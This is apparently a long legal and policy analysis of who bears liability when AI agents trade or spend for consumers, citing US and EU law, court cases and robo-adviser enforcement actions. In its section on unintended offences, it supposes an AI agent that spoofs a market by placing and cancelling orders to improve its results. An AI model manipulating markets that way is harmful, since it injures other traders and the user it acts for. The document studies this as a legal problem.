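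The FTC's cases on children's app purchases are a useful precedent. After parents entered a password on an Apple device, their children could keep buying things in a game for 15 minutes. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents this, and in 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. A federal court later found Amazon liable for charging parents for their children's purchases without consent. In these cases, access to an account did not count as informed consent to every charge, and the saver needs to make a similar argument.

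The saver could not bring such a case, however, because only the FTC can enforce this law. The FTC has no power over banks, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of getting refunds through the courts. It is better suited to stopping a provider from taking hidden commissions than to repaying one customer $160.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, includes an article on contracts that AI agents make for consumers. Chargeflow reports that it would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control their agents. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply a year after the law came into force. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them.

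Product liability law could make developers pay for some of the harm defective agents cause, but it mostly doesn't cover lost money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as money an agent wastes. US courts generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses too.

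### Why refunds don't work for investments

A payment firm can reverse a wrongful hotel charge by returning $580. The right compensation for the loss on the house deposit is much less obvious. Returning $3,300 would restore the original $10,000. But if the saver would otherwise have used a savings account that grew to $10,400 over the same period, they are $3,700 worse off. If they would have used a share fund that fell by 10%, they are only $2,300 worse off.

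Arbitrators who hear claims against US brokers make comparisons like these, but only after deciding that the broker did something wrong. Payment law gives them no way to judge that, because it doesn't define a suitable investment. Regulation E also excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker.

The time allowed for disputes would also be a problem, because customers with 60 days to dispute an agent's trade could wait to see how the share price moved and then dispute only the trades that lost money.

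### Would refunds make people careless?

Someone who expects a refund may instruct an agent less carefully and leave it unwatched for longer. In the first nine months after the UK made refunds for bank scams mandatory, customers made 126,000 claims, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). This is some evidence that refunds did not make people much more careless, since claims would probably have risen if they had.

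The comparison is far from perfect. Banks improved their checks over the same period, and many had already refunded victims voluntarily. Being scammed is unpleasant even for someone who gets the money back, whereas giving an agent a vague instruction saves effort. A customer might also use a generous refund policy to get money back for purchases they simply regretted.

The UK's scam rules limit carelessness by letting banks withhold up to £100 of each claim and refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent. A rule for AI agents could similarly require refunds, minus the first $50, for purchases that broke a recorded condition. The saver would then get back $530 for the non-refundable room. The saver would still bear the $160 overpayment, unless the instruction had asked for the cheapest suitable room.

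## Is a trading agent an adviser, a broker or a tool in law?

The four views start from different readings of what the law already requires. If the agent that lost a third of the house deposit was giving investment advice, some company may have owed the saver an adviser's duties, regardless of its terms of service. If the agent was only a tool, the saver made the trades. A company that places orders for other people may be a broker, and US law allows it to be an adviser too.

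### The tests in US law

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person or firm that gives advice about securities, does so as a business and receives compensation for it, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). SEC staff interpreted the last two conditions broadly in 1987 guidance. They took compensation to mean any economic benefit, so a company need not charge separately for its advice. They also considered a firm to be in the business if it recommended specific securities on more than rare, isolated occasions. A chatbot company that charges a monthly subscription and discusses particular shares with thousands of customers a day could meet both conditions.

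It is less obvious that an agent gives advice, because an agent with discretion may buy shares without recommending them to anyone. In *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977), a case about the managers of an investment partnership, a federal appeals court held that managers advise their clients when they control what to buy and sell with the clients' money. On that reasoning, an agent is more like an adviser if it can trade without asking the user.

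The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting securities transactions for the account of others". Courts look for signs such as handling customers' money, taking part at key points in a trade and earning a commission on each trade. Debevoise warns that anyone who develops or operates an agent built or sold to help people place trades could count as a broker, depending on how the agent works.

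The nearest official guidance is an SEC staff statement of 13 April 2026, which lists 12 conditions under which a company could offer software for trading crypto assets without registering as a broker. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), the company may charge users for each transaction, but it must not exercise discretion or accept payment from trading firms for sending them orders. Companies that recommend investments or take orders don't qualify. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) notes that the statement covers only self-directed trades in crypto assets that count as securities. An agent that picks ordinary shares for its user would therefore fall outside it, because the user doesn't choose the trades and the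 shares aren't crypto assets. Falling outside the statement doesn't by itself make the agent's provider a broker, since the staff described what they would tolerate, not everything the law forbids.

Regulation Best Interest instead applies when a broker makes a recommendation. The SEC has not given "recommendation" a fixed definition, but asks whether a reasonable person would take the communication as a call to act. The more closely a message fits one customer's situation, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

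### When advice is only publishing

The Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". An AI company might argue that its chatbot is a modern version of such a publication. The leading case on the exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*.

Christopher Lowe ran an advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular shares and bullion. The main one's subscriber count ranged from 3,000 to 19,000. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that he was still acting as an adviser.

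Lowe won. Justice Stevens explained that Congress had wanted to regulate people who give personal advice, and that naming specific shares does not make a newsletter personal. The newsletters also had to be disinterested, meaning Lowe was not promoting shares for his own benefit, and nobody suggested that he had timed them to move the market. But the exclusion applies only while communications between publisher and subscriber remain "entirely impersonal". The trial court had let Lowe keep publishing but barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, in person or in individual letters.

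This limit makes it very difficult to treat a trading agent as a publication. The saver's agent read their balances, responded to their instruction and bought shares for their account. Nobody else received the same output. A chatbot's explanation of what an index fund is might still count as publishing, but the same chatbot could be giving personal advice two messages later. A provider would find it hard to prevent that by policing individual sentences. It would be easier to have the chatbot refuse to choose investments for a particular account.

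Free speech might give AI companies a second defence, because the Supreme Court decided Lowe v. SEC by interpreting the Investment Advisers Act and left the constitutional question open. Three justices would have ruled for Lowe on free speech grounds, but even they accepted that the government can license people who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment for that client. An agent that decides how to invest a user's $10,000 is much closer to that description than a newsletter is.

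### Software that told customers what to trade

In the 1990s a company called AVCO sold a program named Recurrence for trading currency futures. Customers paid up to $4,500 for it and connected it to a live feed of market prices, and it signalled when to buy and sell. Judge Sack (2000), in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, described advertisements that told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". In one, AVCO claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. AVCO based its claims on simulated trades, and customers who followed the signals with real money lost heavily.

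AVCO's owner, Anthony Vartuli, argued that the company was a software publisher. The federal appeals court in New York held that it was a commodity trading advisor, roughly the futures market's equivalent of an investment adviser. Vartuli also argued that any false advertising concerned the sale of software, not the trading. The court rejected this too, because the program's whole function was to tell people which trades to make.

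The court's reasoning on free speech is the most useful part of the ruling for AI agents. The court reasoned that AVCO sold the signals for customers to obey automatically, so the words worked like commands to a machine, with a person only passing them on. Recurrence's customers still had to telephone a broker, unless they used one on AVCO's list who would follow the signals for them, whereas an AI agent with access to an account can place the trades itself.

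However, the provider of an agent that trades shares has several grounds for avoiding the same outcome. AVCO had lied about its results, so an honest company would not face the same fraud charges. Commodity law excludes publishers only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their business, which is narrower than the securities law exclusion that protected Lowe. The court also struck down part of the order against AVCO because the order restricted distributing the program as speech, without the analysis that the Constitution requires.

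The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached a similar result the same year in a case about R&W Technical Services, which sold software that used preset formulas to recommend when to buy and sell. Sack quoted that court as observing that the software's only purpose was to choose trades. The maker of a general chatbot could fairly reply that its product has other uses, such as writing code and planning holidays.

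In 2000, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, adopted a rule that fits AI agents better. It exempts trading advisors from registration if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients. A program like Recurrence could qualify if each customer decided whether to act on its signals. An agent trading futures at Webull on an open-ended instruction probably could not, because it directs the account.

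The SEC has applied similar reasoning to shares and options in cases on auto-trading, in which a subscriber authorises a broker to carry out a newsletter's recommendations automatically. In 2006 it settled with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that offered auto-trading, after finding that the company had acted as an unregistered investment adviser. Unlike Lowe's readers, auto-trading subscribers had given up in advance the choice to ignore a recommendation, so the publisher in effect decided what their accounts would buy. Because of the settlement, no court tested the argument, but the case shows that the SEC has treated automatic execution as enough to turn published opinions into something closer to management.

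### The European view of automatic execution

European regulators have been more direct. In 2012 ESMA concluded that a firm is managing a client's portfolio if it automatically carries out another trader's signals in the client's account and the client does not have to act before each trade. ESMA repeated the point in a 2023 briefing on copy trading, in which customers' accounts copy the trades of a trader they choose. The FCA takes the same view in the UK.

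The legal label affects what a firm must do. EU law defines portfolio management as managing investments with discretion under a mandate from the client. A firm needs authorisation to do this and must assess suitability, so it would have asked the saver before the first trade when the money was needed.

Whether the saver approves each order matters here, although it made no difference under ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading. With approvals switched off, the saver's agent chooses and places orders within a mandate, much like a copy-trading service. If the saver must confirm each order, the arrangement looks more like investment advice. In the EU, that also requires a suitability assessment if the agent recommends an investment for that particular person.

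Copy trading is a weaker comparison for deciding which company is the manager. A copy-trading platform usually finds the traders, displays their records and places the copied orders, so regulators can hold it responsible for the whole service. A broker that merely accepts orders from Claude does less, so a European regulator might conclude that the broker is only executing orders and that Anthropic is managing portfolios without authorisation. Anthropic would presumably argue that customers are using Claude to manage their own money, and neither ESMA's 2012 answer nor its 2023 briefing settles that dispute.

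### A general chatbot that the user connects

If the saver had connected Claude to a Robinhood account and typed "grow this", the wording of the Advisers Act would fairly strongly support calling Anthropic an adviser. Claude would have chosen investments for one person's account, the saver might have paid Anthropic for a subscription, and many other customers use Claude in the same way. The Act's exclusion for publishers would not apply.

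Anthropic's best argument is that it is not in the business of investment advice. It sells an assistant for general use, does not charge more when the assistant trades, and did not write the saver's instruction. This argument is reasonable when a customer happens to ask about shares, but weaker once the company knows that brokers let its assistant place orders and that customers regularly use it that way. Under the 1987 guidance, giving regular and specific advice can be enough to put a company in that business, even if it never presents itself as an adviser.

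It is harder to call Anthropic a broker. It does not hold the saver's money or earn a commission, and Robinhood, a registered broker, receives the order and handles the trade. Claude does play a key part by choosing the order and submitting it. But if every company whose software sends an order counted as a broker, so would the makers of much ordinary trading software, and the existing tests give courts reasons to avoid that result.

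Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's legal chief and a former SEC commissioner, has argued that AI platforms give people investment advice without the obligations that brokers carry. The comparison is accurate but incomplete. A broker that told the saver to put the deposit into three small technology companies would have to justify the recommendation under Regulation Best Interest, while a chatbot company giving the same answer has so far faced no such demand. Robinhood has an interest in making this argument because it competes with chatbots to answer customers' questions. It has also opened its customers' accounts to those platforms and disclaimed any supervision of them, so it is partly responsible for the gap that Gallagher criticises.

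Interactive Brokers requires the customer to review every order, The Daily Upside reported. This removes the agent's discretion and makes it easier to describe the customer as the decision-maker. The agent still gives advice, because choosing a share for someone to approve is effectively a recommendation. Regulation Best Interest would apply to that recommendation only if it came from a broker.

Classifying the agent as an adviser might not help the saver much. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act. They can cancel the contract and recover what they paid for the advice. A saver who had subscribed for four months at $20 a month could recover $80, not $3,300. The SEC could still bring a case against the company, and the saver might have a claim under state law. But people who want agents to carry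 an adviser's duties need new rules on compensation as well as a favourable reading of the existing ones.

### A specialised trading agent

A start-up that sells an agent solely to pick and place trades would find it harder to avoid being classed as an adviser. It would advertise the agent as a source of investment decisions, customers would pay a subscription for those decisions, and the start-up could not point to other uses of the product. If it also took a fee on every trade, it would start to look like a broker.

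The start-up could try to stay closer to Lowe by sending every subscriber the same signals. That might work if subscribers decided for themselves whether to trade. If their accounts followed the signals automatically, the SEC could treat the company as it treated Weiss Research. Ignoring each customer's circumstances would therefore be a poor way to escape regulation and would also produce worse advice.

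Programs that carry out a customer's own rules are easier to classify as tools. For example, a customer might decide to hold 60% shares and 40% bonds and have a program restore that split every quarter. The program places orders without asking, but the customer chose the strategy. SoFi's Composer, which runs rules that customers have already reviewed, is close to this model. Classification is harder if the program also wrote the rules, because the customer may not have read them closely.

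Robinhood's Agent Apps divide the work further. A company that sells the same data and share rankings to all its subscribers resembles Lowe's newsletter business. Once an agent combines the ranking with the saver's balance and buys something, the advice is personal. The agent's deployer is then a more natural adviser than the company that supplied the ranking, unless that company was promoting shares for payment.

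### A broker's own agent

The law is clearest for agents that a broker offers in its own app, because a registered firm already owes duties if it makes a recommendation. FINRA says its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral" and apply when firms use AI just as they apply to any other tool. Debevoise concludes that a broker's staff who take share tips from ChatGPT must still meet the best-interest standard for those tips.

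In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's head of regulatory operations, listed "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that member firms were exploring. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the post to 27 January, four months before Robinhood opened to agents. Ruppert wrote that the post created no new requirements or interpretations. FINRA's neutrality also has limited reach, because FINRA oversees brokers and their staff. When a customer brings an outside agent, it is disputed whether the firm is using AI at all.

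That dispute should be easier to resolve for Robinhood's in-app agents, because Robinhood builds the tools and offers the agents to its own customers. Choosing the model behind an agent does not make a customer the author of the agent's recommendations.

In 2001, FINRA's predecessor issued guidance on when brokers' new online services made recommendations. It generally did not count a search tool that let customers filter shares by their own criteria, but it did count a tool that took a customer's goals and personal details and returned a list of specific shares to buy. An agent that answers "grow this" with an order for a particular company is much more like the second tool, even if the customer must tap a button to approve it.

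Switching approvals off does not reduce the broker's duties. FINRA has long treated a broker's discretionary trades as implicitly recommended, since otherwise a broker could avoid its duties by never consulting the client. Its rule on discretionary accounts also requires written permission naming the individual who will exercise the discretion, and a supervisor must promptly approve each discretionary order. A language model is not a "stated individual", and a supervisor could hardly approve orders from 200,000 accounts one at a time. Robinhood would need a different reading of the rule or a change to it.

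Discretion could also make the broker an investment adviser. The Advisers Act excludes brokers only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC explained that unlimited discretion over an account is not incidental, but that limited discretion, such as choosing the time or price of an order, can be. An in-app agent that buys $100 of one company's shares whenever the price falls by 2% would therefore leave Robinhood within the exclusion. An agent told to "grow this", with approvals turned off, could take Robinhood outside the exclusion and subject it to a fiduciary duty.

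Robinhood's strongest reply is that its customers direct the strategy and the agent merely carries it out, a position it takes in its agreement with employee testers. This is convincing to the extent that the customer's instruction contains a strategy, and an instruction like "grow this" contains almost none.

If the best-interest standard did apply, Robinhood would have to do more than add a question about time horizons. Debevoise explains that a broker must be able to show why a recommendation suited the customer, given its cost and the reasonably available alternatives. Many language models cannot reliably identify which information led to their answers. A firm could prompt the model to state its reasons, but it would still need evidence that those reasons determined the choice.

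Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers its AI service, Coinbase Advisor, through a registered investment adviser, but without discretion over customers' accounts. The firm accepts an adviser's duties, and customers still make the final decision. By contrast, when a Robinhood customer turns approvals off, the agent makes the final decision and the company says it is not advising anyone. Coinbase's example shows that companies can offer AI advice under existing law, but not that they can afford to accept the same duties for an agent with discretion, which is the harder case.

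### The questions before the SEC

In their letter of 23 June, the House Democrats asked the SEC 13 questions covering most of these problems. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether the people who provide or control agents would have to act in users' best interests, and whether the SEC had given any platform or AI company formal approval or relief before agentic trading began. The last question matters because a firm with no such relief is relying on its own lawyers' reading of the law.

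The document that the Office of Rep. Bill Foster published has seven members' names on it. Some accounts, including Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), give eight. The difference seems to come from the office's press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), which also lists Brittany Pettersen of Colorado.

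The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly, so the closest thing to an answer is still Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. The members also asked whether the SEC has enough authority over agentic trading or needs help from Congress. The SEC could probably clarify how the law treats brokers' own agents by interpreting its existing rules. A general chatbot raises a harder policy question, because classifying its developer as an investment adviser could subject a very large company to securities regulation over a small part of its business. New statutory duties, such as those in Senator Warner's bill, would avoid stretching the 1940 definition of an investment adviser that far.

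### Offences that nobody intended

Deciding which company is the adviser would not settle who is to blame if an agent manipulates a market. The US ban on spoofing requires proof of intent, and LexBlog explains that other manipulation and fraud rules also depend on a person's state of mind.

These laws still work against ordinary trading programs, because investigators can usually find a person who planned the scheme and used the software to carry it out. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer build software that placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the orders to act as decoys. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict two years later.

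The link to a human plan is weaker when someone only supplies the tool. US prosecutors charged the programmer Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for a trader who used it for spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, and the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, which the government then dropped. A company that trains a general-purpose model has a much weaker connection to any particular trade than Thakkar had.

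In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two automated systems had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known about the other's mistake. The court looked mainly at the programmer's state of mind, because the program could only follow the rules it had been given. That approach works for fixed rules, but nobody writes a rule for each trade a language model makes. If an agent starts placing and cancelling orders because this improves its results, its developers may never have thought about that behaviour.

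An agent might write in its log that it will place a large sell order, wait for the price to fall, buy, and then cancel the sell order. This looks like evidence of intent, and a similar note written by a human trader would be strong evidence against them. But US law does not treat the agent as a person, and a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it. The log would show how the orders came about, but not that the saver or anyone at the company wanted them.

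The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so a provider might be liable if it released an agent that its own tests had shown to manipulate prices. So might a user who noticed the manipulation and let it continue. The spoofing ban does not cover recklessness, because it defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order. The CFTC has repeatedly held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but its December 2024 guidance on AI did not explain how the intent requirement applies to autonomous systems.

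The EU relies less on intent. Its Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose penalties without proving that anyone meant to mislead. That would make an agent's spoofing much easier to punish, since the orders themselves are the evidence. A saver could also be penalised for spoofing they knew nothing about, unless regulators instead penalised the broker or provider that could have detected the pattern.

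## What two decades of robo-adviser oversight show

Regulators have already applied an adviser's duties to software. Robo-advisers register as investment advisers, so the debate was about whether a program could do what the law requires, not whether the law applied. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021), SEC examiners said automated advice had existed for more than two decades. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Ji, 2017) dates the first major robo-advisers to 2010.

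### Could a program be a fiduciary?

On 1 April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division, the state's investment regulator, said that fully automated robo-advisers "may be inherently unable" to act as fiduciaries. The law firm Morgan Lewis includes the statement in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), its collection of documents on automated advice.

Most of the complaint was about the companies' conduct. They chose a client's portfolio from a short questionnaire, and typically did not ask about money held elsewhere, check the answers, or ask later whether anything had changed. One popular robo-adviser's agreement made the client responsible for deciding whether the investments met their needs, and many agreements required clients to indemnify the company for losses. The Division said that a contract could narrow an adviser's duties but not remove the core ones. It conceded in a footnote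 that the law did not stop an internet adviser from complying and that meeting a human did not guarantee good advice.

The statement had little direct effect because it covered only state-registered advisers, and most of the popular robo-advisers had registered with the SEC.

Morgan Lewis replied in October 2016 that an adviser's duty of care depends on the service the client has agreed to buy. A client who hires an adviser to manage one portfolio has not asked for a plan covering all their finances. This fairly answers the complaint about money held elsewhere, but it is a poor reason not to ask what the portfolio is for. Even an adviser hired only to invest the saver's $10,000 would need to know that it was a house deposit.

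Lawyers on both sides of this dispute had industry clients. Morgan Lewis represented the robo-adviser Betterment, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Can a Robot Be a Fiduciary?* (2017). Massachusetts had cited a critical paper that the lawyer Melanie Fein wrote for Federated Investors, a fund manager. Fein read the user agreements of three leading robo-advisers and concluded that the services did not offer the personal advice their supporters claimed.

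Ji, then a law student at Columbia, argued that critics were holding robo-advisers to a higher standard than the law set for people. Research on human advisers gives this some support. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which an adviser's own preferences explained more of the differences between clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or time horizon did. Those clients paid about 2.5% a year in fees, about 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a comparable fund that adjusts its investments as the investor ages.

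Ji thought regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a company can build its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. Charles Schwab had been doing this with its robo-adviser for two and a half years when Ji's article appeared in October 2017.

### What the SEC asked for and what its examiners found

Staff guidance from the SEC (2017), published on 23 February, treated robo-advisers as ordinary fiduciaries with some unusual problems. It offered suggestions rather than new rules.

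Staff had seen questionnaires that asked only for a client's age, income and goals. Some gave clients no room to explain their answers, and some services had nobody to ask clients follow-up questions. The guidance suggested that the software flag contradictory answers. If a client rejected the recommended portfolio for a riskier one, a pop-up could explain why the original might fit better. The guidance also said companies should consider telling clients how the algorithm worked and where it might fail, for example by rebalancing an account without regard to market conditions.

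On compliance, staff suggested that advisers test the code before using it and periodically afterwards, tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and oversee any outside company that wrote or owned the code. The last suggestion closely fits Robinhood's in-app agents because they run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Later examinations found that many companies had not done these things. "Nearly all" of the robo-advisers examined received a letter listing deficiencies, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Many did not test whether their advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on only a few facts about each client, and some had no policy for checking that their algorithms worked as intended. More than half had contracts or other documents with clauses that limited their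 liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty. Massachusetts had complained about the same practice five years earlier.

The findings are less damning than they sound, because SEC examinations of human advisers also often end in deficiency letters, and the alert did not compare the two groups. Some of the failures were in paperwork, such as privacy notices. Still, a company that has never tested its advice cannot know whether the advice suits its clients. The examiners also found that some companies tested their algorithms at least every quarter and that most restricted who could change the code. Advisers whose compliance programmes worked had no deficiencies in portfolio management.

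Dechert, a law firm that advises fund managers, objected that the SEC was treating consistency, the main strength of automated advice, as a failure to give individual attention. It also thought the SEC expected compliance staff and software developers to cooperate more than was yet practical. Betterment had introduced that kind of cooperation eight months earlier, but only after years of errors.

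### The cases against three robo-advisers

#### Wealthfront

Wealthfront's software looked for investments that had lost money. If a client's fund had fallen from $10,000 to $9,000, the program could sell it and buy a similar one, so the client stayed invested and could set the $1,000 loss against taxable gains. This is called tax-loss harvesting. Investors lose the tax benefit, at least for that year, if they buy the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days, which is known as a wash sale.

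From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients of its tax-loss harvesting service that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), nobody had programmed the software to do so. Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or a client asked for a trade. They affected at least 31% of the accounts using the service but made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, so most clients probably lost little.

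Wealthfront breached the Advisers Act's ban on deceiving clients. Negligence is enough to breach that ban, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone at the company meant to mislead. That ban is therefore much easier to apply to software than the ban on spoofing, which requires intent. Wealthfront paid $250,000, a small sum for a company managing more than $11 billion.

The SEC did not say how it found the problem, though examination staff helped with the investigation. On the same day, the SEC (2018) announced an $80,000 penalty for Hedgeable, a much smaller robo-adviser that had advertised its performance using less than 4% of its client accounts, chosen from those with higher returns. The two cases were the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

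#### Charles Schwab

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser. It put part of each portfolio in cash, moved the cash to its own bank, and lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the client. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk.

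Suppose a $10,000 portfolio holds $1,000 in cash at 0.5% interest, and the investments it could have held instead return 4%. The client ends the year $35 worse off:

$1,000 × (4% − 0.5%) = $35

That is equivalent to a 0.35% fee, more than the 0.25% that Robinhood Strategies charged at launch, but it would never appear on a statement as a fee.

Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, which included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid profits and interest. The SEC charged it with misleading clients, but the underlying problem was loyalty, since Schwab had set the cash level with its own revenue in mind. SEC examinations of Schwab contributed to the investigation. InvestmentNews reported that a federal judge had dismissed a class action by Schwab's clients the week before, ruling that a statute barred the court from hearing it.

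Like Wealthfront and Betterment, Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings. In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), it said it was proud to let investors avoid a fee in exchange for holding some cash, and that it did not hide how it made money. Such a bargain is fine if clients understand it. Schwab's clients could see the cash in their accounts, but Schwab had not told them what its analysis showed the cash would cost them.

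#### Betterment

Betterment also offered tax-loss harvesting and told clients that its software scanned their accounts every day. In January 2016 it began scanning them every other day because of limits on trading volume. It did not analyse how the change might affect clients, and three years later it still promised daily scans in some of its marketing.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) covers two other problems. Betterment had not disclosed that its software harvested fewer losses for clients who combined its portfolio with another manager's. Two coding errors also switched off tax-loss harvesting for clients who had turned it on. The averages below come from dividing the SEC's estimates.

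| Problem | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

Betterment learned of both coding errors from outsiders' questions. A client asked about one in June 2018, two and a half years after it began, and another investment adviser asked about the other in January 2019. Betterment then partially compensated some affected clients and paid others nothing. The SEC's investigation followed an examination by its New York office, a routine part of its supervision (SEC, 2023).

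The SEC found that Betterment had misled clients, kept poor records and lacked adequate compliance policies. It also found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing its contract without telling clients. One change, in July 2018, disclaimed liability for failing to harvest a loss. Betterment agreed to pay $9 million to the affected clients, more than twice their estimated loss.

The company had adopted a policy in 2017 that required compliance staff to review software changes, but the false statements remained online until 2019. Until April 2021 it had no adequate procedure for ensuring that its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other. The policy did little until somebody had the job of telling the compliance department that the code had changed.

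These cases show that regulators can hold a company to its duty of honesty when software does the work, including when the company hides a conflict of interest, as in the Schwab case. None of them was about a portfolio that was wrong for the client, so they are weaker evidence about the duty of care, which the saver with the house deposit needed most.

### Did clients do better?

Studies of investors' results provide more evidence about the duty of care. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurna Prabhala and Alberto Rossi examined a tool that an Indian broker offered its customers. The tool used the shares a customer already held to calculate a better-balanced portfolio, then proposed trades that the customer could accept in a few clicks.

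Customers who had held fewer than five different shares gained the most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and performed better. Customers who had held more than ten different shares hardly became more diversified, and they traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance did not improve. In both groups, the tool reduced but did not eliminate some common mistakes, such as selling shares that had risen while holding on to those that had fallen.

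In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus studied a large US service that combined algorithms with human advisers. The service moved clients who had managed their own money out of individual shares and expensive funds and into cheap index funds. People who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or traded often benefited most.

These results support automated advice for beginners, but they come from programs that push people towards diversified portfolios. An agent that buys little-known companies in the AI supply chain may make a portfolio less diversified. The Indian customers who traded more for no benefit are probably a better guide to how experienced traders would use such an agent.

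Robo-advisers also give the same person different advice. FINRA's 2016 report on digital advice included a comparison by the research firm Cerulli of the portfolios seven services would recommend to a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in equities ranged from 51% to 90%. If equities fell by a third and everything else held its value, a client with $10,000 would lose $1,700 with the lowest share and $3,000 with the highest.

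Dmitri Boreiko and Francesca Massarotti studied 53 robo-advisers in the United States and Germany in *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios* (2020). They found that the services distinguished cautious investors from bold ones, but their recommendations for investors of the same type still varied substantially. In 2018, Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz found that some of the questions robo-advisers asked seemed to have no effect on the investor's risk category.

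Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since professionals differ about how much risk a 27-year-old should take. But it means that a completed questionnaire is weak evidence that a portfolio suits the client. To test that, a regulator would need to change one answer, such as when the client needs the money, and see whether the portfolio changes.

### The SEC's abandoned rule on conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed at the problem Ji had identified. It would have applied to brokers and investment advisers that used technology to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. They would have had to test the technology for conflicts of interest before using it and periodically afterwards. They would also have had to eliminate any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors', or neutralise its effect.

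The proposal's largest change from existing law was that disclosure would not have been enough. Schwab got into trouble because it misdescribed its portfolios' cash holdings. If it had fully explained their effect and obtained clients' informed consent, it could probably have kept the same portfolios. Under the proposal, it would have had to show that its revenue was not distorting the portfolios.

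The rule would also have covered Robinhood's in-app agents and required the company to test whether they traded more than was good for customers. When a customer connected Claude to an account, the rule would have applied to Anthropic only if Anthropic counted as a broker or adviser.

Trade groups for brokers and fund managers opposed the proposal, and two of the five SEC commissioners voted against it. They objected most strongly to its breadth. The definition of technology covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that served these purposes, which could include a spreadsheet used to project returns. Firms feared they would have to document conflicts in ordinary tools or stop offering useful ones. Opponents also argued that existing duties already dealt with conflicts, and that the SEC was abandoning a long tradition of letting informed investors decide for themselves.

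The complaint about spreadsheets was a good reason to narrow the definition but a weaker one to drop the whole idea, because a retirement calculator does not place trades. The objection about existing duties was stronger for investment advisers, as the Schwab case shows, than for brokers who say they recommend nothing in self-directed accounts.

*Securities Artificial Intelligence Regulation Recommendations*, an unsigned submission to the SEC, called for stricter rules. Outsiders would review the data behind opaque investment algorithms, and firms would have to justify to regulators why their AI recommended particular portfolios. The SEC's proposal also limited the use of opaque models, allowing a firm to use one it could not fully explain only if it could still identify and deal with the conflicts.

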